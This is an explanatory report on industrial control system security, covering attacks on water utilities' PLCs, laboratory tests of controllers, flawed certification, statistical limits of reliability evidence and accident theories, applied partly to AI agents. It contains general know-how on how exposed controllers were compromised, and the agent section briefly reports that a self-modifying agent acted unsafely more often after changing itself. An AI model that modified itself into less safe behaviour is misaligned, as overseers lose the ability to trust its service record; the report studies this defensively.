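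In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into a PLC at a remote pumping station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attackers needed only a password that the manufacturer had published. The device monitored water pressure, was reachable from the internet, and belonged to a series known to ship with default passwords, according to Censys. The group chose it because its maker was Israeli, and replaced the display with an anti-Israel message. The authority took the system offline and ran the station manually.

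The same campaign compromised at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning by the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies. The attackers also replaced the control program on some of the devices.

### The attacks of 2026

That joint warning was mainly about a newer Iranian campaign, which had been disrupting American PLCs since at least March 2026. Its targets included water, energy and local government, and it affected equipment from three large manufacturers. In some cases the attackers disabled the logic that shuts equipment down or raises an alarm, so a process could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site they kept most of the PLC's program, so the equipment still ran, but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. They could not have overridden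 a float switch wired directly into a pump's power supply. The FBI, CISA and others report that only a few of the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

A wider wave of attacks on water systems followed in late July. It affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone, according to Cheek. The town of Braham lost its computerised controls and briefly shut down its well and treatment plant. In Plymouth, cellular communications failed at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations.

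Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the controllers' addresses and passwords, which cut operators off from their equipment. Some systems lost pressure and others flooded. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and some utilities told customers to boil their water. The notice does not identify the attackers or connect these attacks with the Iranian campaign.

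The damage depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Operators lost their readings if the PLC only monitored equipment, and could also lose the pumps if it controlled them. The FBI and EPA advised utilities to practise running their systems by hand.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its own alert about the modems on the same day. As Censys reports, CISA warned that operators, vendors or system integrators (firms that assemble and install control equipment) may have added cellular modems without documenting them, and that routine security scans may not include them. For example, an integrator might build a pumping station and add a modem so that its engineers can correct faults without driving there. The utility's records list only a pump and a PLC. When the utility scans its own addresses, it doesn't find the modem, because the modem's address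 belongs to the phone company. The utility therefore doesn't know there is a connection it could close.

An integrator may also use the same setup for all its customers. The FBI and EPA noticed similarities in the networks that outside firms had set up for several victims, and warned that this could let attackers repeat a successful attack on other customers.

The attackers didn't need an undiscovered flaw in the controllers' software, which accepted commands as its designers intended. The missing test was an attempt to reach the PLC from an outside computer on several different days. This test costs almost nothing, and anyone could have specified it after the official warnings of 1997 and 2004. The attacks therefore support the claim about skipped tests in cases where the utility knew about its modem. If an installer had left the modem off the records, the utility couldn't have known what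 to test, and the record-keeping was at fault.

Attackers targeted refrigeration systems as well as water that year. *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) describes waves of attacks across Europe, and SecurityWeek reports cyberattacks on roughly 700 French supermarkets, for which nobody has claimed responsibility.

### Why most exposed devices have caused no harm

Most exposed devices have never been part of a reported attack. The 75 or more that the Iranian group compromised from 2023 amount to about one for every 500 exposed hosts in the United States. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices and asked why the attacks that researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had "yet to materialise", even though the number of vulnerable devices had kept growing. Mirai was malicious software that took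 over large numbers of household cameras and routers in 2016.

Decoys give a rough estimate of how often exposed control systems are attacked. *Using Global Honeypot Networks to Detect Targeted ICS Attacks* (2020) describes 120 realistic decoys in 22 countries, which recorded about 80,000 interactions in 13 months. Only nine of these were malicious uses of an industrial protocol. That is one for every 14 years a decoy spent online, about as long as many controllers stay in service. Skilled attackers may have recognised the decoys and avoided them, so the rate for real devices could be higher. Still, a typical owner who connected a PLC to the internet in 2010 probably heard nothing more about it.

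This is reasonable evidence against the claim that an exposed device will soon be harmed. It is weaker evidence about the future, because attacks depend on people's motives as well as on the equipment, and motives can change. The FBI, CISA and others thought that hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel had probably led to the recent increase in Iranian attacks. Attackers can also reach many similar devices within days, so the average rate over quiet years is a poor guide to how many could be attacked in a single week. A town can usually run one pumping station by hand for a day, but it may not have enough staff to run all of them that way, and in July neighbouring towns had the same problem.

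The variety of control systems gave them some protection. They differ so much from one site to the next that most of the attacks observed up to 2020 came from skilled people who had studied a particular target. The July attackers didn't need to do this, because changing an address or a password has much the same effect whatever the PLC controls. More damaging attacks, such as altering a program so that the pumps run outside their safe limits, still require some understanding of the plant. Laboratory tests in autumn 2026, including one by the consultancy Booz Allen that SecurityWeek reported, indicate that AI makes attacks on control systems easier.

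## Laboratory tests of control equipment

Laboratory tests show how many of the devices tested can cope with bad input, which accident reports and internet scans don't. Since about 2005, outsiders have tested control equipment in ways its makers apparently had not. Most controllers passed the earliest tests, which were mild, but hardly any passed the later ones.

### CERN's test stand

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, buys the kind of industrial controllers that factories use. It set up a test stand to find out how well they would cope with an ordinary computer network. *(No) Security in Automation!?* (Lüders, 2008) describes 53 tests on more than 30 devices, mostly PLCs, from seven makers. CERN tested some devices more than once, with different versions of their built-in software (firmware).

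The testers used two widely available programs. They used the first, a free tool called Netwox, to try to make the device stop responding. They succeeded in 25% of cases, and each of those devices worked again only after someone switched it off and on. The second, Nessus, runs about 10,000 security checks, and IT departments routinely use it on web servers. The device completed the Nessus scan with only minor problems in 68% of the tests. Nessus found serious holes, such as access without a password, in 15%. The device crashed during the scan in the other 17%, so an IT department's routine check could have stopped a pump.

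Results from an earlier stage were worse. Control Global's *CERN seeking secure COTS controls, networking for collider* reports that 68% of 25 devices passed the Netwox test and 57% passed the Nessus test. The later total is probably better because it includes newer firmware, which Lüders says often did better. This suggests that manufacturers could fix the faults once they knew about them. But most of the devices were idle during the tests, and PLCs that were exchanging data, as they would in a working plant, were much more likely to lose communication.

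Lüders (2007) told colleagues, "I can stop any PLC at CERN," adding that this took only an Ethernet connection. An engineer's mistake or a virus could also stop them. When CERN showed its test results to the manufacturers, they replied, "There is no market demand for having security in PLCs!"

The makers had clearly not tested these devices for use on a network, even though they sold them with Ethernet connections and anyone could have run the same two programs on them.

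### Basecamp and the DNP3 tests

In 2011 a researcher found serious faults in PLCs made by Siemens. Some engineers thought it unfair to single out one company because they believed all such devices had similar problems. Digital Bond, a security consultancy, set up Project Basecamp to check, according to its *PLC Security*. Six volunteers examined seven devices, one of which stopped working for good early on. *PLC Security* reports that the volunteers found hidden ways in, poorly protected passwords and ways to replace the control program. CISA's official alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, lists the makers of all six remaining devices as affected, so Siemens was not unusual.

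The makers learned of the results when the volunteers presented them at a conference in January 2012. Computerworld reports that the team was also adding working attacks to a public testing tool. An ICS-CERT official questioned the decision to publish before telling the makers (Threatpost, *More from Basecamp*). Digital Bond's founder, Dale Peterson, had hoped the publicity would make owners demand better equipment. A week later he asked in a post, "Where is the outrage?" (listed in his *2012 Articles*, 2012).

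In April 2013, Adam Crain, a programmer, and Chris Sistrunk, an engineer at an electric utility, began a larger study and reported what they found to the manufacturers first. They tested software for DNP3, a protocol that control centres use to exchange messages with substations. About 75% of North American power facilities used it, according to Dark Reading's *Power Utility Substations At Risk* (2014). Crain had written a fuzz tester that sent nearly valid messages with deliberate inconsistencies. These messages got further into the program than purely random data, which would mostly have failed the first checks. When Sistrunk tried the tester on equipment in his lab, the equipment broke.

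By January 2014, testers had reported 28 flaws, and only two of the products they tested had none. *Bolt-On Security Extensions for Industrial Control System Protocols* (Crain and Bratus, 2015) reports that a single malformed message could disable nearly every maker's product. More than 80% of the flaws were in the code for the top layer of the communication protocol, which takes up hundreds of pages of the standard, compared with 28 pages for the two lower layers. The tests did not cover some of the most complicated optional features, which Crain and Bratus thought almost certainly contained more flaws.

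About half of the affected makers had issued patches by then. One withdrew its product, two fixed the flaw without telling customers, and one gave up after a couple of attempts. COPA-Data, which makes SCADA software, did best. It ran the free version of Crain's program on its own product and reported the flaws itself, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2014). A maker therefore needed only a download and some staff time to run the missing test. The head of the DNP3 users' group pointed out that a few products had passed, so it was possible to write sound software for the protocol.

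### OT:ICEFALL

Ten years after Basecamp, the security company Forescout published a much larger study called OT:ICEFALL. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) describes how the team examined 45 product families from ten makers, chosen because they were common among Forescout's customers. The researchers recorded the devices' network traffic and took their software apart to see how it handled commands. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability. Only 51% of the devices checked in any way who was sending a firmware update, and 78% did not use a cryptographic signature to show that the update was genuine.

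The work took fairly little labour. Forescout's *OT ICEFALL* reports that analysing one secret protocol took one person between a day and two weeks, although complex systems took five to six months. CISA (2022) published advisories on the flaws. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* gives the project's final count as 61 flaws in products from 13 makers.

Some makers disagreed with the findings. Emerson did not consider several of them vulnerabilities, and Yokogawa took the same view of its unsigned firmware. One maker never replied, and another delayed publication for months because it had no patch ready. Wetzels and colleagues accepted the maker's view in fewer than five cases and published 10 to 15 findings without the maker's agreement. Forescout sells network monitoring, which it recommends as a partial remedy, so it had an interest in finding flaws. But makers apparently either never disputed or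 stopped disputing about 40 of the 53 flaws in the paper.

Not all of these flaws came from missing tests. Nine involved protocols that had no check on the sender at all and, as with Modbus, the makers must have known this without a test. More than 20 others were in products whose password or encryption didn't work properly. Those are better evidence for the claim about skipped tests, because the makers had tried to secure their products and had not found out that the protection was easy to get around.

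### Why certified products failed

In OT:ICEFALL, 74% of the product families had a security certificate. Every family had trivial flaws, certified or not, so a buyer could not have used the certificate to avoid them. Certified products may still have had fewer flaws each.

One reason is that many certifiers check whether a security feature exists but not whether it resists misuse. Suppose a standard requires that only authorised engineers may change the program in the town's PLC. The maker supplies password-protected software for the engineer's laptop. The certifier confirms that the software connects with the right password and not with a wrong one, so the product meets the requirement. But if only the laptop checks the password, the PLC will accept the same commands from any other computer. Wetzels and colleagues found products with this weakness.

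The certifier could notice it only by studying the messages between the laptop and the PLC. Makers often keep the protocol for these messages secret, and certifiers typically have between a few days and two weeks to assess everything, according to Forescout. They run fuzz tests only on protocols whose specifications they know. A certificate may also cover only part of a product, and a maker can leave out the parts most likely to fail.

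The security levels in IEC 62443, the main international standard for control system security, add to the problem. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, and level 4 covers attackers working for a state. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more. Certifiers are unlikely to re-examine the old requirements, so a password check they approved as protection against accidents can end up in a product certified as protection against state attackers.

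In ISTQB's terms this is verification, a check against written requirements, but the buyer probably wanted validation. Some makers also had certificates for their development process. KBI.Media's *OT:ICEFALL*, a repost of Forescout's closing text, asks how these makers could have missed such shallow flaws. Forescout adds that its criticisms did not apply to every maker.

### The closed-network reply

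Makers and standards bodies have often replied that the equipment was never meant for open networks. After the DNP3 tests, the protocol's technical committee wrote that "SCADA protocols were designed for use on trusted networks". Dale Peterson's *DNP3 Master Fuzzing* calls this an old excuse. The committee's reply is partly fair, because DNP3 dates from 1993, when such messages mostly travelled over private lines, and because the owner decides what to connect a device to.

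But the reply doesn't match how makers sold the devices. Lüders wrote in 2008 that PLCs, and even some valves and temperature sensors, connected directly to Ethernet and came with web servers and e-mail functions, though a controller on a sealed network has little use for e-mail. Makers also advertised many of the products in OT:ICEFALL as "secure by design". Buyers would be unlikely to conclude from this that their own networks had to provide the security.

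Owners did not always install the devices on closed networks either. Forescout found more than 5,000 of the affected devices on the public internet, a small part of the total that scans have found. Even a private network may include many unstaffed substations, each with a line to the control centre. Peterson warned that bad messages from one substation could stop the software that monitors all of them. Firewalls of the time couldn't prevent this because they had to let DNP3 messages through. The mandatory security rules for the US grid exempted the older serial lines, although the same flaws affected them.

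A closed network also doesn't protect against faults that start inside it, such as those Lüders mentions: broken devices that flood the network with data and engineers who load a program into the wrong controller. Makers that wanted customers to rely on a secure network could at least have told them what it had to keep out, but Wetzels and colleagues found the makers reluctant to share such information.

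### From a crash to physical damage

Engineers can crash a controller on a test bench without harming anyone. The best-known test of physical damage, called Aurora, took place at Idaho National Laboratory in March 2007. A generator has to turn in step with the grid before a circuit breaker connects the two. If the breaker closes at the wrong moment, the grid forces the generator into step and puts a violent strain on its shaft. The testers opened and closed the breaker out of step several times, which damaged a 3.8 MVA diesel generator, big enough to power a small town. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the Department of Homeland Security released a video of the test, and the video caused concern throughout the industry.

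Accounts differ on whether the generator had an independent limit, a relay that stops the breaker from closing out of step. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) says the test ran without one, on the assumption that an attacker had disabled it. Control Global, a trade magazine, says that independent consultants had set up all the usual protection, including these relays, and that it was fully enabled. If Control Global is right, the usual limits were not enough, which is more worrying than a test showing what can happen without them. Neither account is neutral, since GE was promoting its own relays as a remedy and the magazine was arguing that the industry had done too little.

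Control Global says that operators had accidentally damaged equipment this way many times before the Aurora test and called it a "million-dollar mistake". The Aurora test used only one generator, so it cannot show how often others would survive.

None of the laboratory tests measured how often these faults cause harm in service. A fault causes harm only if something sends the bad message, the device fails, and the other protection is missing or inadequate. For example, if the PLC at the town's tank hangs while the pump is running, the float switch still prevents a flood. In an advisory on one of the DNP3 flaws, CISA likewise left each organisation to work out the impact from its own equipment and operations.

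### Whether devices have improved

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) concludes that manufacturers are beginning to produce much more secure devices. But owners will keep using older devices for years, and many leave known flaws unpatched.

Newer tests have found many vulnerabilities in control equipment. Nozomi Networks' *Fooling the Master* reports 19 in one Pepperl+Fuchs device. In December 2026 the security firm Limes Security announced that it had found about 40 in CODESYS, software that runs the control program inside many PLCs. The worst lets an attacker take over a controller without logging in. ThreatRoundup's *PLC2Shell* (2026) says that more than 10 million devices from over 500 makers contain CODESYS, and that nobody has reported an attack using the flaws.

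Each of these studies covers a single product, and a long list of flaws may only mean that someone looked hard. The studies cannot show whether the average controller is better than it was in 2005. Repeating CERN's two tests on a sample of current models would be inexpensive and would give better evidence.

The makers' response has improved more clearly than the devices. Makers told CERN that there was no demand for security, while CODESYS had fixes for 13 of 26 affected products by early December, according to The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026). But the fixes may not reach every owner, because PLC makers often sell CODESYS under their own brand. Wetzels and colleagues describe a case involving ProConOS, a similar program used by at least 13 makers. In 2014, an official notice of a flaw in ProConOS named only the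 program's supplier. In 2016, another notice described the same flaw in a Yokogawa controller without mentioning that it was already known.

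## What testing and past service can prove about reliability

A laboratory test can prove that a control system has a fault. A test that finds no faults, or ten years of service without trouble, is less conclusive evidence that the system is reliable, but it is often the best evidence its owner has. Statisticians can calculate the strength of this evidence with a simple formula, and it is surprisingly weak for claims of very high reliability.

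### Three divided by the hours

Suppose the town's tank controller fails at random, once in 100 hours on average. It has a 0.99 chance of getting through any one hour, so its chance of getting through 300 hours is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.05. If a controller has run for 300 hours without failing, then either its failure rate is below one in 100 hours or its owner has had luck that comes up about one time in 20. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours.

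More generally, if failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still believable:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

This is an upper limit and not an estimate. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

| Hours without failure | Time on one machine | Highest believable rate | Failures a year at 100 sites, at that rate |
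|---|---|---|---|
| 8,766 | 1 year | 1 in 2,922 hours | 300 |
| 3 million | 342 years | 1 in a million hours | 0.9 |
| 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1 in a billion hours | 0.0009 |

The last row is a real target, since aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has an advisory table for software already in use elsewhere. For the strictest of four levels, the table lists three billion hours without failure at 95% confidence, according to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability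 and the Misuse of Statistics*.

The middle row fits the alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout. Mike Unum, a manager at its maker, GE Energy, told The Register in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault, and that he was not sure more testing would have found it. He was probably right about the testing, but that record did not rule out a rate of up to one failure in a million hours. At that rate, there would be nearly one failure a year across 100 sites, and GE had more than 100 customers for the system. The failure in Ohio was therefore consistent with GE's record. A utility that did this calculation in advance would have had good reason to plan for the alarms failing.

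### The two papers of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 applied this to software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of a program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

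The two NASA researchers then tried a shortcut, plotting how a program improved as testers removed bugs and extending the line. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

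Littlewood and Strigini explain that later bugs take longer to find because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves the program very little. In their example of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the program can give confidence that it hasn't.

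They also give a rule of thumb for an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for T hours without failing:

chance of surviving another t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has even odds of working for another. By this rule, GE's three million hours gave even odds of meeting the fault within the next three million. A hundred sites would run that many hours in about three and a half years. An observer with good reasons for trusting the program can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. If someone wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000, the test adds almost nothing to what they already believed.

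Both papers show that nobody can demonstrate very high reliability by testing software before it goes into service, even if the software is that reliable. They don't show that critical software is unreliable. Butler and Finelli also predicted that major disasters would become more frequent unless engineers changed their methods, but this doesn't follow from their statistics.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had read a fixed numerical limit into their earlier paper. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But a simulated test is only as reliable as the simulator and the program that checks the output, so once a test exceeds a certain length, those become the main source of doubt.

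Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. Daniels and Tudor argue that a program doesn't corrode or wear out. It is either right or wrong for a given input, and if it fails once, it will fail every time the same circumstances recur. Defenders of the statistics agree, but reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so their timing can be treated as random. This reply works well for a controller whose inputs depend on the weather and on thousands of people turning on taps, but badly for faults triggered by a particular moment in time.

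### When old hours stop counting

Daniels and Tudor give two examples of such faults. One program counts its runs in a memory cell that can hold numbers up to 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for almost four years, or about 35,000 hours, before failing on 29 February 2020. Running copies at a hundred sites wouldn't have revealed the fault sooner or provided a hundred independent tests, because all the copies would have failed on the same day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

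Future use also has to resemble past use. The GE fault occurred only when an unusual combination of alarms arrived within milliseconds, and engineers could reproduce it only by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* quotes a consultant who blamed the number of unusual events happening at once. Operators need alarms most in such busy hours, but if, say, only 1% of the three million hours were that busy, the relevant record was 30,000 hours, and the limit for busy hours was one failure in 10,000.

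The software also has to stay the same. According to Daniels and Tudor, any change restarts the count unless someone can justify carrying the old evidence over. Any failure also restarts it, even if programmers fix the cause. There is better evidence of reliability for a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing than for one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and was repaired each time, even though neither has any known faults left.

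These conditions matter because companies often defend a product as "proven in use". Daniels and Tudor report that industry has lobbied strongly for software to be accepted in critical systems because of its service history, even if it was not developed to any safety standard. IEC 61508 accepts such a history only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. They write that small changes can badly damage reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still some evidence. They are probably right about most changes, but DSC's telephone outages of 1991 began with a change that had seemed too small to test.

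How useful an old record is depends on how confident someone is that the new conditions are no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. In their example, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 new summer ones, and further winter driving soon adds little. The car itself doesn't change in this example, and the researchers left software updates for future work.

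A maker's past success adds only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If all ten of a company's previous products succeeded, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

### Counting an agent's tasks

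The same formula applies to AI agents, though counting tasks is more natural than counting hours. If an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a mistake, its error rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. If it turns customers' typed requests into trades at a broker that handles 10,000 requests a day, it could make about 30 wrong trades a day. To show that fewer than one request in a million goes wrong, the broker would need to check three million trades in a row and find them all correct.

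The 1,000 tasks may also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI agents, derived its cases from 76 source tasks and resampled whole tasks to calculate its margins of error, because cases from the same task tend to have similar outcomes. In the worst case, where every version of a task has the same outcome, 1,000 successes on 76 tasks would count as only 76 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 4%.

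A log can also mislead if it doesn't record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count failures without distinguishing between types, such as false alarms and missed dangers. They found that even cautious use of these records can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions". A utility that logs only whether its agent "failed" would count a needless call to an operator the same as a pump left running.

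A new model version restarts the count of past service, because the program that makes the decisions is different even if the agent keeps its name, tools and instructions. The new version may well be better on average, but the utility or broker needs to know that it is no worse at their particular job, and a higher score on a general benchmark doesn't establish that. Editing the instructions or adding a tool can also restart the count. Software suppliers have always issued updates, so agents differ from PLCs in degree, but a PLC might run the same program for ten years.

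Some agents learn from their own experience, so they change without anyone installing an update. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, SEAgent, completed 39.5% of the tasks in a safety test unsafely before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. In other experiments, agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later, dangerous ones. Their trouble-free service caused the new weakness, which is the opposite of what "proven in use" assumes.

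Many agents make few decisions, which makes them easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system acts only once a day, and a tester can try each decision in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. An agent that adjusts one set point each morning is close to this case. A utility could replay thousands of past mornings in a simulator within days, although a language model takes longer than a tenth of a second to answer. The utility would have to trust the simulator and repeat the test for each new version of the agent.

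### Proofs, limits, backups and staged release

Formal proof is one of several ways engineers can rely less on testing. They show mathematically that a program meets a written specification. For the tank, they could prove that the PLC never leaves the pump on when the calculated depth is above 5 metres. The proof would cover every possible reading, including those no tester thought of, so it would not depend on hours of trouble-free operation as evidence. But if the sensor cable were cut, the tank would appear empty, and the PLC would flood the hillside while still meeting its specification. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world.

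Proofs can also contain mistakes, and in 2011 they noted that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that proof is practical only for systems that engineers designed with it in mind. Language models were not designed that way, and nobody has fully specified the right response to every sentence a customer might type. For an agent, a proof could more realistically cover the ordinary code around the model, such as a check that stops orders above a certain size from leaving the broker.

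Simple independent limits offer more for less effort. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a complex program paired with a second safeguard so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, state the resulting ceiling:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex one fails × chance that the simple one is flawed

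Suppose the PLC fails to stop the pump in at most one filling in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the design of the float switch is faultless. Even if a flawed switch failed every time the PLC did, the tank would overflow in at most one filling in 100,000. Showing that the PLC alone was this reliable would take 300,000 fillings without a failure, or about 410 years at two fillings a day. Showing that it meets the easier target of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 fillings, or about four years, and engineers get the rest of their confidence from inspecting the switch. The calculation leaves out rust and wear, which a technician has to check for separately, and the switch can't keep the town's tank from running dry.

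An independent limit also avoids some of the trouble with updates. Salako and colleagues point out that a system with an added safety monitor should fail only where the old system would have failed too, so the old record still counts. In rare cases, though, adding a safeguard has made a system less safe. If the program being limited changes, someone also has to confirm that the limit still covers everything the new version can do. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats this check as part of any safe update. For example, a new version of the tank software might start using a second pump that nobody has wired to the float switch.

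When the backup is another complex program, the calculation depends on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered a system that runs once a second and takes the majority result from three versions, each written by a different team and each failing once in a million runs. Assuming independent failures, they multiplied the failure rates and got about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the figure could be as bad as one in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of a program the same million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

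Diverse versions still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same experiment, which found that a majority of three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version on average. But an owner cannot tell how much a particular set of backups helps without testing them together, which raises the original problem of how much testing can prove. FirstEnergy's backup server in 2003 ran the same alarm program as the main server, so it had no diversity. Two AI agents built on the same model would have much the same weakness.

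When nobody can be sure beforehand that a system is reliable, staged release limits the damage a failure can do while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving cars, in which a company expands its fleet only as fast as its record of safe driving supports a stronger prediction of safety. This can be slow. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb, a company that doubles its total operating hours at each stage has an even chance of a failure during each one. To keep that chance at 10%, each stage may add only a ninth of the hours already completed, so reaching ten times the initial hours would take about 22 stages.

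Few companies would be that patient, and most have other reasons for trusting their software, so they release it faster. Even a slow release can miss faults that appear only under special conditions, as Knight Capital's did, or faults like AT&T's, which spread only once most of a network runs the same code.

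## Competing explanations of why it kept happening

By the 1990s engineers knew about regression tests and independent limits, and they knew how little a good service record proves, yet similar failures continued for another thirty years. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have offered overlapping explanations that lead to different predictions. More testing would have helped little if these systems are too complex for anyone to foresee how they will fail, but known tests would have worked if the problem was that firms gradually dropped them or never had a reason to pay for them.

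### Complexity

The most pessimistic explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he identified two dangerous properties of systems. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means the parts have no slack between them, so a change in one reaches the others before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure.

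Perrow also argued that extra safeguards add complexity, which creates new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed for safety broke off in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Safeguards also spread several infrastructure failures. AT&T's switches disabled one another as they recovered, and FirstEnergy's backup server took over the program that had just brought down the main server. Knight Capital's $7.5 million loss in 2011 followed a disaster recovery test.

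Dulac and colleagues accept this point about safeguards but object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Other remedies make a system simpler or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. On the town's water tank, an overflow pipe to a stream would make overfilling harmless whatever the PLC did.

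The AT&T outage raises another difficulty for Perrow's theory, which is that an accident can be unforeseeable as a whole and still depend on a fault that an ordinary test would find. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that he distinguished system accidents from ordinary component failures by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. AT&T's designers had not anticipated that switches would keep resetting one another, so the outage was a system accident by this definition. But it started with a misplaced statement that a test of a single switch would probably have exposed.

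### Drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained accidents by the ordinary pressures of work. Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organisation as moving around in a space with three boundaries. Beyond one of them it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last it has an accident. The model works as follows:

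1. Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people constantly try small variations in how they do it. Rasmussen compared these to the random movements of molecules in a gas.
2. Managers reward variations that save money, which moves the organisation away from bankruptcy. Staff prefer those that save effort, which moves it away from overload.
3. Both pressures push towards the remaining boundary, the one where accidents happen. Nobody knows exactly where it is, as *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out in a guide to the model.
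4. Hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so neglecting one of them usually has no visible effect. People conclude that they are still at a safe distance.
5. Eventually several layers are weak at once, and a normal variation in somebody's work sets off the accident.

Suppose the town's utility used to test every change to the PLC's program on a spare controller, which took a day. An engineer skips the test for a small change, and nothing goes wrong because the float switch would stop an overflow anyway. The maintenance department also stops its yearly test of the float switch, which meant lifting it by hand. Nothing goes wrong then either, because the PLC has always stopped the pump. Each shortcut is reasonably safe only if the other department hasn't taken one, and neither knows that the other has.

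Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had separately cut costs. He thought that without the final mistake, another would eventually have set off such an accident. A safety campaign counters the pressures only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra margin that designers add. He believed the most promising remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

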